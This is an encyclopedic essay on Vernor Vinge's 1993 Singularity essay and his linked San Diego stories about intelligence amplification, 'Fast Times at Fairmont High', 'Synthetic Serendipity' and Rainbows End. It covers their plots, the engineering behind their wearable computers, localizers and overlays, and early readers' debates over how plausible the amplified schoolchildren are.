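# Rainbows End, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" and Vernor Vinge's fiction of gradual intelligence amplification

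## Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification and the three stories built on it

*Rainbows End* is a 2006 science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. It is the last and longest of three linked stories, after the novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) and the short story "Synthetic Serendipity" (2004). The stories are set in San Diego in the 2020s, where people wear computers in their clothing, see computer imagery through contact lenses and solve many problems with help from strangers on the network. All three are about intelligence amplification (IA), which means using tools, networks or biology to increase people's intellectual abilities rather than building a separate artificial mind.

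Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. Outside science fiction, people know him mainly for the Singularity, his name for the point when greater-than-human intelligence exists and drives events that people cannot foresee.

Vinge's first story about intelligence amplification, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), follows Norman, a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer by radio. Norman accidentally gains access to everything in the US government's main databank and uses the knowledge to escape, but he is an ordinary chimpanzee again once he strays out of the link's range.

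### The 1993 essay

Vinge made his general case for IA in an essay that he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce an intelligence greater than the human one within thirty years, and named four routes by which it might do so:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
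- Large computer networks "wake up", together with the people who use them, as superhuman entities.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Every route but the biological one depends on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady growth of hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used an analogy with evolution to explain why it would matter so much. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from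 other animals, and it could use its speed to make even more capable successors.

Vinge observed that people who speak of superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He called the contrasting approach, through networks and interfaces, intelligence amplification (IA), and thought it was very likely the easier one. One of his reasons was that IA had already begun, mostly without its developers noticing, since every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, even one with no network connection, could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

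Vinge's main argument is that amplifying a human mind is easier than building a mind from nothing. Engineers who start from nothing must work out what a mind is and then make a machine that does all of it, while those who amplify a person only have to add to a working mind, in which the hardest design problems have already been solved. Vinge cited two precedents from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an accessory to more primitive, crystal-based replicators, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are a great driving force of evolution. Vinge called this support "conjectural", which is fair, since neither case involves intelligence.

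IA also avoids the old dispute over whether machines can have minds, although Vinge did not press the point. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds, and Vinge allowed that if they were right there might never be a Singularity. But a person using a computer already has a mind, and neither argument rules out amplifying it.

The engineering argument works as long as engineers can leave the human part alone, and Vinge's own remarks on brain implants show its limits. A slow link into the brain seemed feasible to him, because the brain could learn to use it even if surgeons placed it imprecisely. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but to build one, researchers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous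 web of electrodes with great precision. A fast connection that added new pathways to the brain would be far harder still. Its builders would have to find out how a mind works, just as AI researchers must. The argument is therefore strongest for devices that work through the eyes, ears and fingers, which are the kind most of Vinge's later characters use.

The second gap is that the argument gives a reason to think IA is easier to start, but much less reason to think it will go as far as a machine intelligence could, since the human at the centre keeps the same brain.

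Vinge wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI research, which he thought should continue because he expected AI and IA to help each other. He proposed a list of projects that an ordinary computer science department could take up, several of which paired one person with one machine. Programmers could take problems normally given to a computer alone, such as finding the highest point in a space of many dimensions, and design displays that let a person's intuition guide the search. Artists could work with graphics programs as partners. Decision-support software, which in 1993 tended only to give answers, could also take guidance from its user. Chess organisers could admit teams of a human and a computer to some tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, and Vinge wanted to know whether a person and a program together could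 play better than either alone. He hoped these tournaments would help IA as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI.

Other projects on the list bear more directly on the stories. One was an interface that let people use computers and the network away from a desk. Vinge noted that companies were already working hard on this because it was profitable. Another was software for groups. He suggested treating a team on a local network as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order that would keep its attention on the task and draw on each member's expertise without the member's ego getting in the way. The largest was the Internet, as a tool made of people and machines together. He thought progress there was the fastest and that people vastly underestimated it. He had not established that IA was clearly safer than AI, but he recommended these projects because they might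 give humanity more options.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the change to superhuman intelligence might come "in the blink of an eye". In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the change takes only a few days or even a few hours, from a soft takeoff, in which it takes years. A hard takeoff sounded to him like the stuff of nightmares. In a soft takeoff, he thought people might have time to plan and to build good feeling with the new entities. He illustrated the soft kind with a world full of small networked processors, and the San Diego stories are also set in such a world.

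### From novella to novel

"Fast Times at Fairmont High" first appeared in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* in November 2001 and won the 2002 Hugo Award for best novella. "Synthetic Serendipity" followed in July 2004 in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical and electronics engineers. In an accompanying article, *Mike Villas's World*, Goldstein (2004) explained that Vinge had adapted the story from a forthcoming novel, and asked engineers how close its gadgets were to reality. Goldstein also quoted the 1993 essay's line about intimate interfaces, which presented the story to the magazine's readers as a picture of that particular route. Goldstein was sympathetic to Vinge, who thanks him in the novel's acknowledgements.

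Vinge was still finishing *Rainbows End* in April 2005. Tor published it in May 2006, and it won both the Hugo and the Locus Award for best science fiction novel in 2007. Vinge deliberately left the apostrophe out of the title, which is also the name of the retirement home where two of the characters live. Chapter 35 is titled "The Missing Apostrophe". In 2007 Vinge put the whole text online for free. That August, adrianhon (2007), in *Cyberspace the Singularity Belief Circles oh my*, pointed readers of the discussion site MetaFilter to it, and the blog Boing Boing also announced it.

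The novel leaves a good deal open, above all what Rabbit is. Stewart Brand reported in "Vinge's Singular Vision" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2006) that Vinge was planning a sequel to explore that question, but Vinge never published one. His last novel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), belongs to a different series, and according to the SF Encyclopedia he published only two very short pieces after it, both in *Nature*.

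The three stories share a setting but not a continuous history. Vinge reworked the same material each time, changing names and roles. In the novella, a schoolboy named Juan Orozco must complete an exam project without the network. He works with a classmate, Miriam Gu, and they are joined by her grandfather William, who is growing a new nervous system as part of a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Bertie Todd, a friend Juan knows only through the network, has been supplying him with memory-enhancing drugs and steering him from a distance.

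*Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004) keeps Fairmont High but renames the boy Mike Villas. A player who appears as a giant lizard pays Mike to befriend the school's elderly students, retirees who have come back to retrain. One of them is Xiaowen Xu, a chip designer who retired from Intel in 2005 and can no longer follow a current technical paper. Mike helps her build tiny flying machines. At the end he compares the lizard's English with that of his teacher, Louise Chumlig, and evidently finds a match.

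The novel goes back to the boy's earlier name but makes the grandfather, now called Robert Gu, the main character. The chip designer becomes Xiu Xiang, whose old papers were on computer security.

| Role | "Fast Times at Fairmont High" | "Synthetic Serendipity" | *Rainbows End* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolboy | Juan Orozco | Mike Villas | Juan Orozco |
| Granddaughter | Miriam Gu | – | Miri Gu |
| Grandfather treated for Alzheimer's | William | – | Robert Gu |
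| Retired engineer back at school | – | Xiaowen Xu | Xiu Xiang |
| Retired university administrator | – | Ralston Blount | Winston Blount |
| Hidden organiser | Bertie Todd | a giant lizard, apparently the teacher | Rabbit |

The last row matters most for understanding what Vinge thought of amplified people. In each version, someone unseen gets others to do small jobs whose purpose they don't know. In the short story, that someone seems to be a teacher who wants a lonely boy and some lonely old people to discover that they can help each other, and everyone benefits. In the novel, the same kind of arrangement ends in treason and a military strike on a university campus.

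Vinge dedicated *Rainbows End* to "the Internet-based cognitive tools that are changing our lives", and named Wikipedia, Google and eBay as examples. By the standard of the 1993 essay, all three already count as IA. They appear in the fiction as ordinary tools. When the lizard asks Mike Villas whether he has heard of Pick's syndrome, a form of dementia, Mike looks it up on Google in the middle of the conversation, and eBay backs the contract for his pay. Vinge meant readers in 2006 to see the novel's world as an extension of tools they already used.

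### The plot of *Rainbows End*

In the prologue a European intelligence officer, Günberk Braun, discovers that someone has tested a new weapon, a virus with almost no symptoms that made infected people crave honeyed nougat when they saw a certain advertisement at a football match. In chapter 1, *Mr. Rabbit Visits Barcelona*, Braun and a Japanese colleague, Keiko Mitsuri, join the Indian spymaster Alfred Vaz in hiring Rabbit, an unidentified agent who appears as a cartoon rabbit, to get into the San Diego biology laboratories they suspect. Braun and Mitsuri do not know that Vaz runs the project himself and hopes to use mind control to stop humanity from destroying itself. Rabbit recruits local helpers by offering them what they most want. The most important is Robert Gu, a famous and cruel poet who has been cured of Alzheimer's but has lost his gift for verse. Robert lives with his son Bob,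 a Marine officer, Bob's wife Alice, an intelligence analyst, and their daughter Miri, and studies at Fairmont High with Juan. He joins the former dean Winston Blount, the veteran hacker Tommie Parker and the librarian Carlos Rivera in a plot against a businessman, Max Huertas, who is shredding the university library's books to digitise them. While two belief circles, communities that each maintain a shared imaginary world, fight a mock battle for the library, the four men enter the laboratories and set down devices for Rabbit, and Miri and Juan go after them. Alice collapses on duty, partly because of something Robert did at home for Rabbit. Braun's side tries to destroy Rabbit by revoking the digital certificates its programs rely on, and the campus network fails as well (chapters 29 and 30). Xiu Xiang calls for help by flashing a signal off the night haze, and Bob sends in marines, who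 burn out the launcher that Vaz is using to ship away his experimental mice. Robert, pinned under a cabinet, holds back molten rock to save Miri and loses most of his left arm (chapter 32). Vaz slips in among a film crew, and Vinge does not say what becomes of him. The government lets the four plotters go but keeps watching them. Alice comes home from hospital much weakened and returns to the forced training that had injured her before she has recovered. Robert takes up network engineering and learns that his former wife Lena, whom he believed dead, is alive, but she answers none of his messages (chapters 33 to 35). In the epilogue Rivera tells Robert that a new treatment has cured the brain damage Rivera suffered from forced language training, which is exactly what Rivera had asked of Rabbit. Rabbit may therefore have survived, and Robert, who has made his peace with losing his poetry, wonders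 whether he might get it back.

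## How the wearable computers, overlays and localizers work

In chapter 4 of *Rainbows End*, Juan Orozco walks to school along a flood-control channel with the twins Fred and Jerry Radner. He shrugs and twitches slightly, and the suburban houses above the channel turn into timbered halls with pennants flying. The twins see the same halls. Fred thinks the design is old, so Juan drops it and the ordinary canyon comes back. To show the halls, the computer in Juan's clothing must recognise the gesture, work out where Juan is and which way he is facing, draw the scene in his contact lenses, and send the twins the data they need to see it from where they stand.

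Vinge seldom explains this equipment, although it was part of the series from the beginning. *New Vernor Vinge collection includes a new story* (Garcia, 2002), a notice for Vinge's fans, lists localizers, shared imagery and disposable clothing with built-in processors among the features of "Fast Times at Fairmont High". Goldstein's article in *IEEE Spectrum* gives the fullest explanation.

### Reading a gesture

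A contracting muscle produces a faint electrical signal, which doctors can measure with electrodes on the skin. In the wearable that Goldstein describes, electrodes in the clothing pick up the signal, an amplifier strengthens it, and conductive threads carry it to chips that turn it into numbers. Software then checks whether the wearer moved on purpose and, if so, looks the movement up in a library of gestures. A shrug can call up an overlay, as Juan's does. In silent messaging, or "sming" in the novel, a series of twitches spells out text, which the wearable sends by radio to someone else's lenses.

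Detecting a movement is easier than deciding whether the wearer meant it, because people shrug and fidget all day. Goldstein thought that clothing able to pick out deliberate signals was still years away. Blair MacIntyre, who worked on augmented reality at Georgia Tech, expected wearers to adapt. He told Goldstein that people could learn to type with muscles they had never used for it, as long as the device's feedback was consistent enough to learn from.

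The characters have to learn to use their wearables. In chapter 11 Robert Gu spends a week trying commands that mostly fail, and feels a small thrill whenever one works. Juan is fluent in "ensemble coding", which combines small gestures with eye movements over menus, and can run a search while he seems to be listening to his teacher. Some of his classmates visibly tap their fingers. Winston Blount can read a silent message but has to answer it aloud (chapter 5).

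The speed of silent messaging is harder to believe. In chapter 4 the teacher, Louise Chumlig, sends Juan a 22-word reprimand during a pause so short that the class thinks she is looking at her notes. A typist at 80 words a minute would need about 16 seconds. Chumlig would have to use gestures that stand for whole phrases, or a program that finishes her sentences, and neither appears in the scene.

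Laboratory systems in 2004 were far slower. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Chuck Jorgensen's team placed button-sized electrodes around the larynx and detected nerve signals from people reading silently. According to Goldstein, their software recognised the ten digits and simple words such as "stop" and "go", enough to browse the web hands-free. Thad Starner, a Georgia Tech researcher Vinge kept in touch with, wore a computer around campus, but carried it in a shoulder bag, typed on a one-handed keyboard and read from a display clipped to his glasses.

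### Measuring position with radio pulses

Vinge based his localizers on the work of Robert Fleming and Cherie Kushner, whom he thanks in the novel's acknowledgements. They had founded a California company, Aether Wire & Location, and had worked on the idea for about a decade with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and other government sponsors. Goldstein reported that by 2004 they had a pager-sized device that could give its location to within a centimetre.

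A localizer exchanges radio pulses with about a dozen neighbours, all within 10 to 20 metres. It sends out a train of pulses, a neighbour answers, and the localizer times the exchange:

distance = c × (T − r) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, T is the total time, and r is the time the neighbour takes to answer. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. If two nodes are 15 metres apart, the pulse and the answer each travel for 50 nanoseconds, or 100 nanoseconds in total. To measure the distance to within a centimetre, the node must detect a two-centimetre change in the round trip. Light covers two centimetres in about 67 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

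The answering time also causes error, because it can be much longer than the pulse's flight time. If the neighbour takes 100 microseconds to answer and the two nodes' clock rates differ by one part in a million, the first node's value for r will be off by 100 picoseconds and its distance estimate by 1.5 centimetres. A cheap localizer therefore needs quick replies, or some way to compare its clock with its neighbour's.

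Aether Wire used ultrawideband radio, which sends weak pulses across at least 500 megahertz of spectrum. A wider band allows shorter pulses, which are easier to time. With 500 megahertz, a pulse can last about two nanoseconds and span 60 centimetres as it travels. On a 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel, it would last about 50 nanoseconds and span 15 metres, the same as the distance between the nodes.

A single distance only places a neighbour somewhere on a sphere around the node, so the nodes also share their distance measurements with each other. Each cluster can then work out its own shape. Distances alone don't determine where that shape is, which way it is turned, or which of two mirror images is correct, so engineers would also have to give the network the map positions of at least four nodes that do not all lie in one plane.

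If the nodes of such a mesh were 15 metres apart on a square grid, a square kilometre would need about 4,400 of them, and San Diego County, with some 11,000 square kilometres of land, would need nearly 50 million. In the novel, nodes litter the ground. In chapter 8, Robert kicks something metallic on a desert track, sees its three antennas and throws it into the bushes. James Pulizzi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares the nodes to pigeon droppings in an Italian square.

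In both "Synthetic Serendipity" and the novel, the Radner twins lead their friend to a hole in the mesh, a clearing with no localizer within thirty feet. Nodes there cannot fix their own positions, so the network cannot aim the lasers that carry fast data and can only roughly locate sensor readings. Jerry Radner has a replacement node loaded with access codes from an uncle who works for the county. The boys knock down the old node and let the new one join the mesh, which then lists them as county employees, and they walk into an amusement park without paying. Thirty feet is nine metres, well within the range Goldstein gives, so either Vinge's mesh is denser than Goldstein's or the trees are blocking the signals.

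### Keeping an overlay in place

To overlay a castle on a hill, Juan's wearable must measure which way he is facing as well as where he is. Suppose it compares the positions of two nodes 20 centimetres apart on his collar. If one position is off by a centimetre, the direction will be off by nearly three degrees, and a castle 200 metres away will move by 10 metres. An error of half a millimetre will move it by only 50 centimetres. Goldstein says the localizers in Vinge's amusement park track players to a fraction of a millimetre.

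Half-millimetre accuracy requires timing accurate to about three picoseconds. Nodes could get closer to that by averaging, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. Averaging 400 pulses would reduce a random error of one centimetre to half a millimetre. At 40 million pulses a second, the lowest rate Goldstein gives, that takes only 10 microseconds. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that stay the same, such as the extra distance a pulse travels when it bounces off a wall. A real system would probably combine localizers with cameras and motion sensors.

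The nearest real equivalent in 2004 was ARQuake, built by Bruce Thomas, Wayne Piekarski and their colleagues at the University of South Australia. They removed the ground, sky and buildings from the shooting game *Quake* and used a head-mounted display to place its monsters on their own campus. Players carried a notebook computer in a backpack and a gun that vibrated when they fired it at monsters. The system located players by satellite and tracked their movements with magnetometers, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Goldstein reported that the game worked well when a monster was more than 10 metres away. At close range, positioning errors made monsters appear to walk through walls, and the system lost track of players within a metre or two of a three-storey building. Piekarski dealt with this by placing everything interesting in open areas.

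Vinge's characters see their overlays through contact lenses. An eye cannot focus on an ordinary picture that lies on its surface, so the lenses "paint" the retina with light. Microvision, a company in Washington State, already made a bulkier display of this type, with tiny lasers and a scanner 2.5 millimetres across that swept the image over the retina. The company had red and blue lasers but was still waiting for suitable green ones. John R. Lewis, a research fellow there, told Goldstein that he could build a prototype small enough for a contact lens for $5 million to $10 million. A lens moves with the eye, so the image of a castle has to shift across the lens every time Juan glances sideways if the castle is to appear to stay on its hill. The wearable must therefore track his eyes as well as his head.

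Juan's wearable presumably sends the twins a description of the halls and their coordinates, rather than a copy of his picture, which would show the halls from where he is standing. Each twin's wearable can then draw the halls from its owner's position, because localizers put all three boys on one map. The same method would work for the imaginary worlds of belief circles. It also explains why people can refuse an overlay, since each wearable draws its own picture. Robert, for example, waves away the official view of the university campus (chapter 11).

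Vinge also shows overlays with small errors. When Zulfikar Sharif, a graduate student in Oregon, first appears in Robert's bedroom, his image looks solid, but its shadows fall the wrong way and its shoes sink a quarter of an inch into the floor (chapter 11). A convincing overlay requires the right position and an accurate model of the room's lamps and surfaces, and an error in any of these reveals that the image isn't real.

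Touch requires a real object in the right place. The amusement park's computers disguise robots as dinosaurs. MacIntyre pointed out to Goldstein that such a robot must be nearly the same size and shape as the dinosaur, or it will bite people at the wrong moment.

### Delay

An overlay that arrives late can make people ill. Will Wright, who designed *The Sims*, told Goldstein that the virtual image lagged behind the real view when players turned their heads, and most people became nauseous. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said that the realism in Vinge's story would need delays of 10 milliseconds or less. The room-sized systems that he and others were building had delays of 40 to 50 milliseconds. If a head turns at 100 degrees a second, a 50-millisecond delay puts an object two metres away about 17 centimetres out of place, while a 10-millisecond delay puts it 3.5 centimetres out.

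A wearable can correct for its owner's head movements without using the network, but data about other people's movements has to travel from wherever they are. A signal in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip can reach at most 1,000 kilometres, even with no processing delay at either end. San Diego and New York are about 3,900 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 39 milliseconds.

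The travel time of light was not the main problem in 2004, however. In a demonstration in 2000, Lanier's team let people in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and Armonk, New York, linked through a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh, move virtual furniture together. A signal can travel that path of about 1,000 kilometres and back in roughly 10 milliseconds. If such systems took 40 to 50 milliseconds, most of the delay came from cameras, computers and network equipment, which engineers could make faster.

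Lanier favoured putting the computer midway between the users, where it would predict what each of them should see next. If two people are 2,000 kilometres apart and the computer is beside one of them, the other waits 20 milliseconds for a response. A computer in the middle can respond to both in 10. But wherever the computer is, one person's movement still takes 10 milliseconds to reach the other, and the reaction takes another 10 to come back.

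The novel's spies use the same limit to locate callers. When Rabbit appears in Alfred Vaz's office in Mumbai, Vaz's analysts use the network delays to estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that Rabbit is calling from North America (chapter 9). A quick reply would prove that the caller was close, because no signal travels faster than light, but a nearby caller can also reply slowly by waiting before answering, so the analysts have good reason to give a probability.

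### Robert Gu and touch at a distance

Robert has to deal with network delay in a school project. In chapter 33 he and Juan present a joint performance of Beethoven by students in Boston and in Punta Arenas, Chile, about 11,300 kilometres apart. Light in fibre would take at least 56 milliseconds each way. The cheap network they use also passes the sound through hundreds of relays, and the delay varies by up to several hundred milliseconds, a variation engineers call jitter.

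The usual fix for jitter is to hold everything back until the late data arrives, which makes the delay steady but longer. An audience won't notice the longer delay, but musicians trying to play together will. Robert's program, which he calls a gimmick, inserts delays that it keeps adjusting based on the network's usual behavior, the score and each performer's timing (chapter 34). It works because the music is predictable. When several million people suddenly tune in, their traffic upsets the predictions, and the performance becomes ragged before it comes together in the last two seconds.

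A small company, Comms-R-Us, then asks him to try the idea on touch. In the epilogue Vinge describes delay as bad for video, worse for voice and "absolute death" for touch. Touch works as a loop: a hand pushes an object, feels it resist and changes its push. If a hand moves at 50 centimetres a second towards a distant wall, over a link with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, it travels five centimetres past the point where the wall should have stopped it before the machine at its own end can push back. The machine then has to push hard, which throws the hand away from the wall, and this correction also arrives late. The person and the machine can keep shoving each other back and forth. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the hand overshoots by only five millimetres.

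Robert goes to the university library to study robots that simulate touch well at close range. When a student reaches for the image of a book, a robot moves into place, shapes its surface to match, and stays in contact as she turns the book over. Robert thinks that doing the same between two people far apart would be extremely hard, but that a service with a person at only one end might be possible. Goldstein described a similar shortcut for the dinosaur's bite, in which the player's own wearable could store the details of the dinosaur's teeth and jaws and drive the machinery in his shirt directly. This works because a book or a jaw is predictable enough for a nearby computer to imitate, which another person's hand is not. Touch between distant people is still an unsolved problem at the end of the novel.

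### What wearing does for thinking

Some overlays, such as castles, costumes and new colours for the sky, change how the world looks without helping anyone understand it. The same equipment can also let people do things they could not easily do unaided.

Recall is the simplest function of the wearables. Juan lets his attention wander in class and, when the teacher looks at him, replays the last few seconds. In "Synthetic Serendipity", Mike Villas matches the giant lizard's English with his teacher's using his recording of the morning, which he could not have done from memory. Pulizzi notes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the characters record one another without asking permission. When Xiu Xiang starts to explain the mathematics of her shop project in chapter 8, Juan doesn't follow the explanation and just saves it.

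Wearing also lets people see from other places and calculate from what they see. Juan, an ordinary schoolboy, looks at the classroom through other students' viewpoints and through cameras in the room, and the county's maps show him a drainpipe fifteen feet under his shoes. In chapter 8 he records three seconds of a mechanical clock Robert has built, feeds the movement into an old mechanics program and learns that one lever should be a quarter of an inch longer. Robert, who isn't wearing but has an unusual natural gift, has already worked out the same answer in his head.

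Shared views can combine two people's abilities. In the short story, Mike makes Xiaowen Xu's laptop show the parts list as he sees it. She notices that some little wings look unstable, he finds software to steady them, and she works out the power supply. They soon have a flying machine that neither had planned.

An overlay can also help its wearer without giving him information. Before speaking to the forbidding Blount, Juan covers him with the image of a buffoon (chapter 5), which gives Juan the nerve to start a conversation.

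Most of the uses that help people think need only the least advanced equipment. Replaying a lecture, searching a database or borrowing a camera does not need localizers accurate to a fraction of a millimetre or a reply within 10 milliseconds. Xu does her part on a laptop, and in chapter 12 Tommie Parker's ancient laptop picks out details of a demonstration that Blount misses through his lenses. In 2004, Starner could already search the web while walking. The hardest engineering in the stories goes mainly into making imaginary things look and feel real.

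Wearing a computer also weakens attention and understanding. Juan follows navigation arrows through his school and climbs two flights of stairs without noticing. In chapter 7 Robert asks his granddaughter Miri whether she has heard of Ezra Pound. Within moments she brings up the poems, the essays and a good deal of later criticism, but she thinks Pound was a woman.

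## The schoolchildren of "Fast Times at Fairmont High"

Vinge makes his largest claims for wearing in "Fast Times at Fairmont High". Its thirteen-year-olds tackle mathematics problems that are mostly harder than those of the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American university students in which the median score is often 0 or 1 out of 120. Juan Orozco learns a programming language in a morning that took his father's generation three years. Eighth-graders keep a careful distance from fifth-graders. Networked clothing would be a very powerful form of intelligence amplification if it could do all this, but Vinge's children also have a memory drug, other people's answers and a lifetime of practice with the equipment, and it is not obvious which of these explains their abilities.

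### Finals week

Juan is in the eighth grade at Fairmont, a junior high school on a former riding ground in northern San Diego County. The school's final exams differ mainly in how much help it allows.

| Examination | Own wearable | Outside network | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | No | No |
| Vocational | Presumably | No | No |
| Unlimited project | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Local project | Yes | No | Teammates who are physically present |
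| Unaided skills | No | No | Not stated |

For the vocational exam, pupils must learn some dull trade very quickly. In the unlimited project they may use any legal resource, but to pass, a team must bring in three times each member's school fees. For the unaided exam, the principal, Mr Alcalde, plans to send pupils somewhere safe and old-fashioned, perhaps an Amish village, with no network or computers. He thinks everyone should be able to cope when systems fail. The pupils dread this exam, which they call the naked exam. Vinge never shows it.

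### The night at Torrey Pines

Bertie Todd, who attends from Chicago as an image, pushes Juan into doing the local project with Miri Gu, a clever and bossy classmate. Miri already plans to search Torrey Pines, a park on the coast, where she believes the film studio Foxwarner has hidden the opening of its summer production. In the story, studios plant clues in the real world and let the public find them and help make up the rest. mssv's *Fast Times at Fairmont High*, a blog post from September 2002, praised this as a new idea about entertainment. If Miri and Juan find the production first, their school will get a part in the script, and they will be sure of a top mark.

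Miri's evidence is thin. Rangers have closed the park several times without a convincing reason, and two famous biologists have come to San Diego for a conference announced less than 18 hours ahead. She has also rented views from tourists' equipment and noticed small changes in the plants, bats and owls around one canyon.

The park bans network nodes because dead ones become toxic litter, so the children can't run searches there and lose most of their overlays. They bring old Marine Corps goggles, vests full of half-dead batteries and two probes with ground-penetrating radar. Miri's grandfather William comes as a chaperone. Just before they go in, a parcel from Bertie flies down to Juan with a bag of experimental biodegradable nodes.

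Juan scatters the nodes down the canyon. One sends back a picture of a mouse looking straight at it, and soon several mice are rolling the node away. The radar shows tunnels in the sandstone. Juan drops in more nodes, which the mice carry deeper, and the stolen one sends a picture of a chamber about 60 centimetres across. Dozens of white mice sit in rows around a fire. Three are on a raised spot in the middle, and the largest holds what looks like a spear.

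William thinks they are escaped laboratory animals, slightly cleverer than ordinary mice. Miri thinks the scene is too much like a film poster to be natural, and expects Foxwarner to admit staging it by dinner time the next day. William traps four of the mice in the empty parcel, which can fly itself to a depot in the hills, and launches it to give them a chance to get away. The story ends at noon the next day, before Miri's deadline. By then a film crew in the desert has cancelled its bookings with Juan's mother, which Juan thinks Miri would count as evidence for her theory. But Foxwarner has announced nothing, and Vinge leaves open whether the mice are real.

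### What Juan knows about Bertie

On the way to the park, Miri asks Juan whether he has ever met Bertie in person. He hasn't, though he spent most of a week with Bertie over the network at Thanksgiving. Bertie showed him museums, his house and his parents, and Juan argues that it would have been almost impossible to fake so much.

Bertie fakes a good deal, however. Miri's friend Annette thinks she is working with an old lady from Armonk, who is really Bertie. He also boasts that a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is really a committee he sits on. A committee could presumably pose as a schoolboy too. Even a valid credential doesn't prove who is speaking. At the school assembly, the image of a pupil named Patsy Washington objects to the unaided exam, and the connection carries her personal certificate, but Juan is fairly sure that her father is doing the talking.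 Later, when Juan arrives at the Gus' house, Miri burns out several tiny devices that someone, probably Bertie, has hidden on his clothes.

The children guess for fun that Bertie is a corporate team, an old Chinese war program or the network itself, come to life. William hints at a much more ordinary explanation, apparently that Bertie pesters Miri because he likes her, and Vinge doesn't say who is right.

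Juan learns more from how Bertie treats him. Bertie has sent the nodes without the start-up command or the picture format, presumably so that Juan will have to call him for help and let him into the project. The nodes also seem to use research that Juan did earlier for Bertie, who had passed it off as a puzzle. Juan got the pills through Bertie too. After Juan's family joined a medical study, Juan showed Bertie his own data, and Bertie circulated it as an anonymous challenge and came back with a drug. While talking to Miri, Juan begins to suspect that Bertie offers drugs to many acquaintances and becomes close friends with the few for whom they work well. The next morning he doesn't answer Bertie's messages.

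### Hal Finney's objection

Some early readers found the changes in people convincing. Dyer-Bennet (2002), in *Book Note*, wrote that the story seemed to take place shortly before the Singularity, and that he nearly went out to look for a wearable computer after reading it. The programmer Hal Finney was more doubtful when he reviewed the novella in April 2002 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to improve human beings through technology.

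Finney (2002), in *Vinge's Fast Times*, called the overlays and localizers "completely believable", but could not see how better displays and connections would make the children so much more competent. He did not think the drugs explained it either, because nothing in the science of the time pointed towards them, and because most of the pupils did not take them but still had to master the same skills. He did find the cheating quite plausible, since adults could hardly hope to catch pupils who were always connected.

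Finney's summary overstates the story in places. He wrote that the children solved Putnam-level problems "with ease", but Juan gets four of the ten questions wrong. Only two pupils in the school, Miri and Bertie, answer them all, and Bertie, who is hopeless at abstract problems, gets his answers from other people. Juan, who takes the pills, is also the only pupil Vinge says learned a language in a morning.

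But six right answers would still be extraordinary for a boy whom Vinge describes as average. The drug would not explain them, because Vinge writes that it does little for pure mathematics. Vinge instead credits the teacher's lessons in problem-solving and symbolic software, which manipulates formulas as well as numbers. The mathematics exam is therefore the best test of Finney's objection.

The next day, Finney (2002) turned the objection into a challenge. He asked readers to find a single question on the 2000 Putnam paper that a substantial fraction of a junior high school class could answer with augmented reality and mathematical software, even if the children had used them since they were babies.

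One of the more approachable questions on that paper asks for a proof that there are infinitely many whole numbers n for which n, n + 1 and n + 2 are each the sum of two squares. A computer search quickly finds examples, such as 8, 9, 10 and 80, 81, 82. In both, the middle number is a square. If the middle number is x², the last two numbers are no trouble, since x² = x² + 0² and x² + 1 = x² + 1². Only x² − 1 still has to be a sum of two squares, and it will be if

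x² − 1 = 2y²

because 2y² is y² + y². The computer can search for solutions to this equation too, and finds x = 3, y = 2, then x = 17, y = 12, then x = 99, y = 70. Each solution leads to the next if one replaces x with 3x + 4y and y with 2x + 3y. Symbolic software can confirm that the new pair always works:

(3x + 4y)² − 2(2x + 3y)² = x² − 2y²

The right-hand side equals 1 for the old pair, so the left-hand side equals 1 for the new one. Therefore, there are infinitely many solutions.

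The software does the searching and the algebra, but the pupil has to notice the square in the middle, think of making the two remaining squares equal, guess the rule and understand why it proves the claim for infinitely many numbers. A gifted thirteen-year-old with good teaching might manage that. It seems very unlikely that a large part of a class would, or that an average pupil could do it for six harder problems in one exam. Juan gets four answers wrong even with his software, so Vinge isn't describing a program that writes whole proofs. Such programs now exist, and a child with one could hand in a perfect paper without understanding any of it.

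### Early habit and the blue pills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the children's abilities sounded reasonable. In *Re: Vinge's Fast Times*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected wearables to be something like an extra sense by the late 2020s. He thought the youngest users would handle them best because they had started while their brains were most adaptable. He noted that a fifth-grader could already sometimes beat an experienced adult at a keyboard, and that this would be easier to imagine with a much richer interface.

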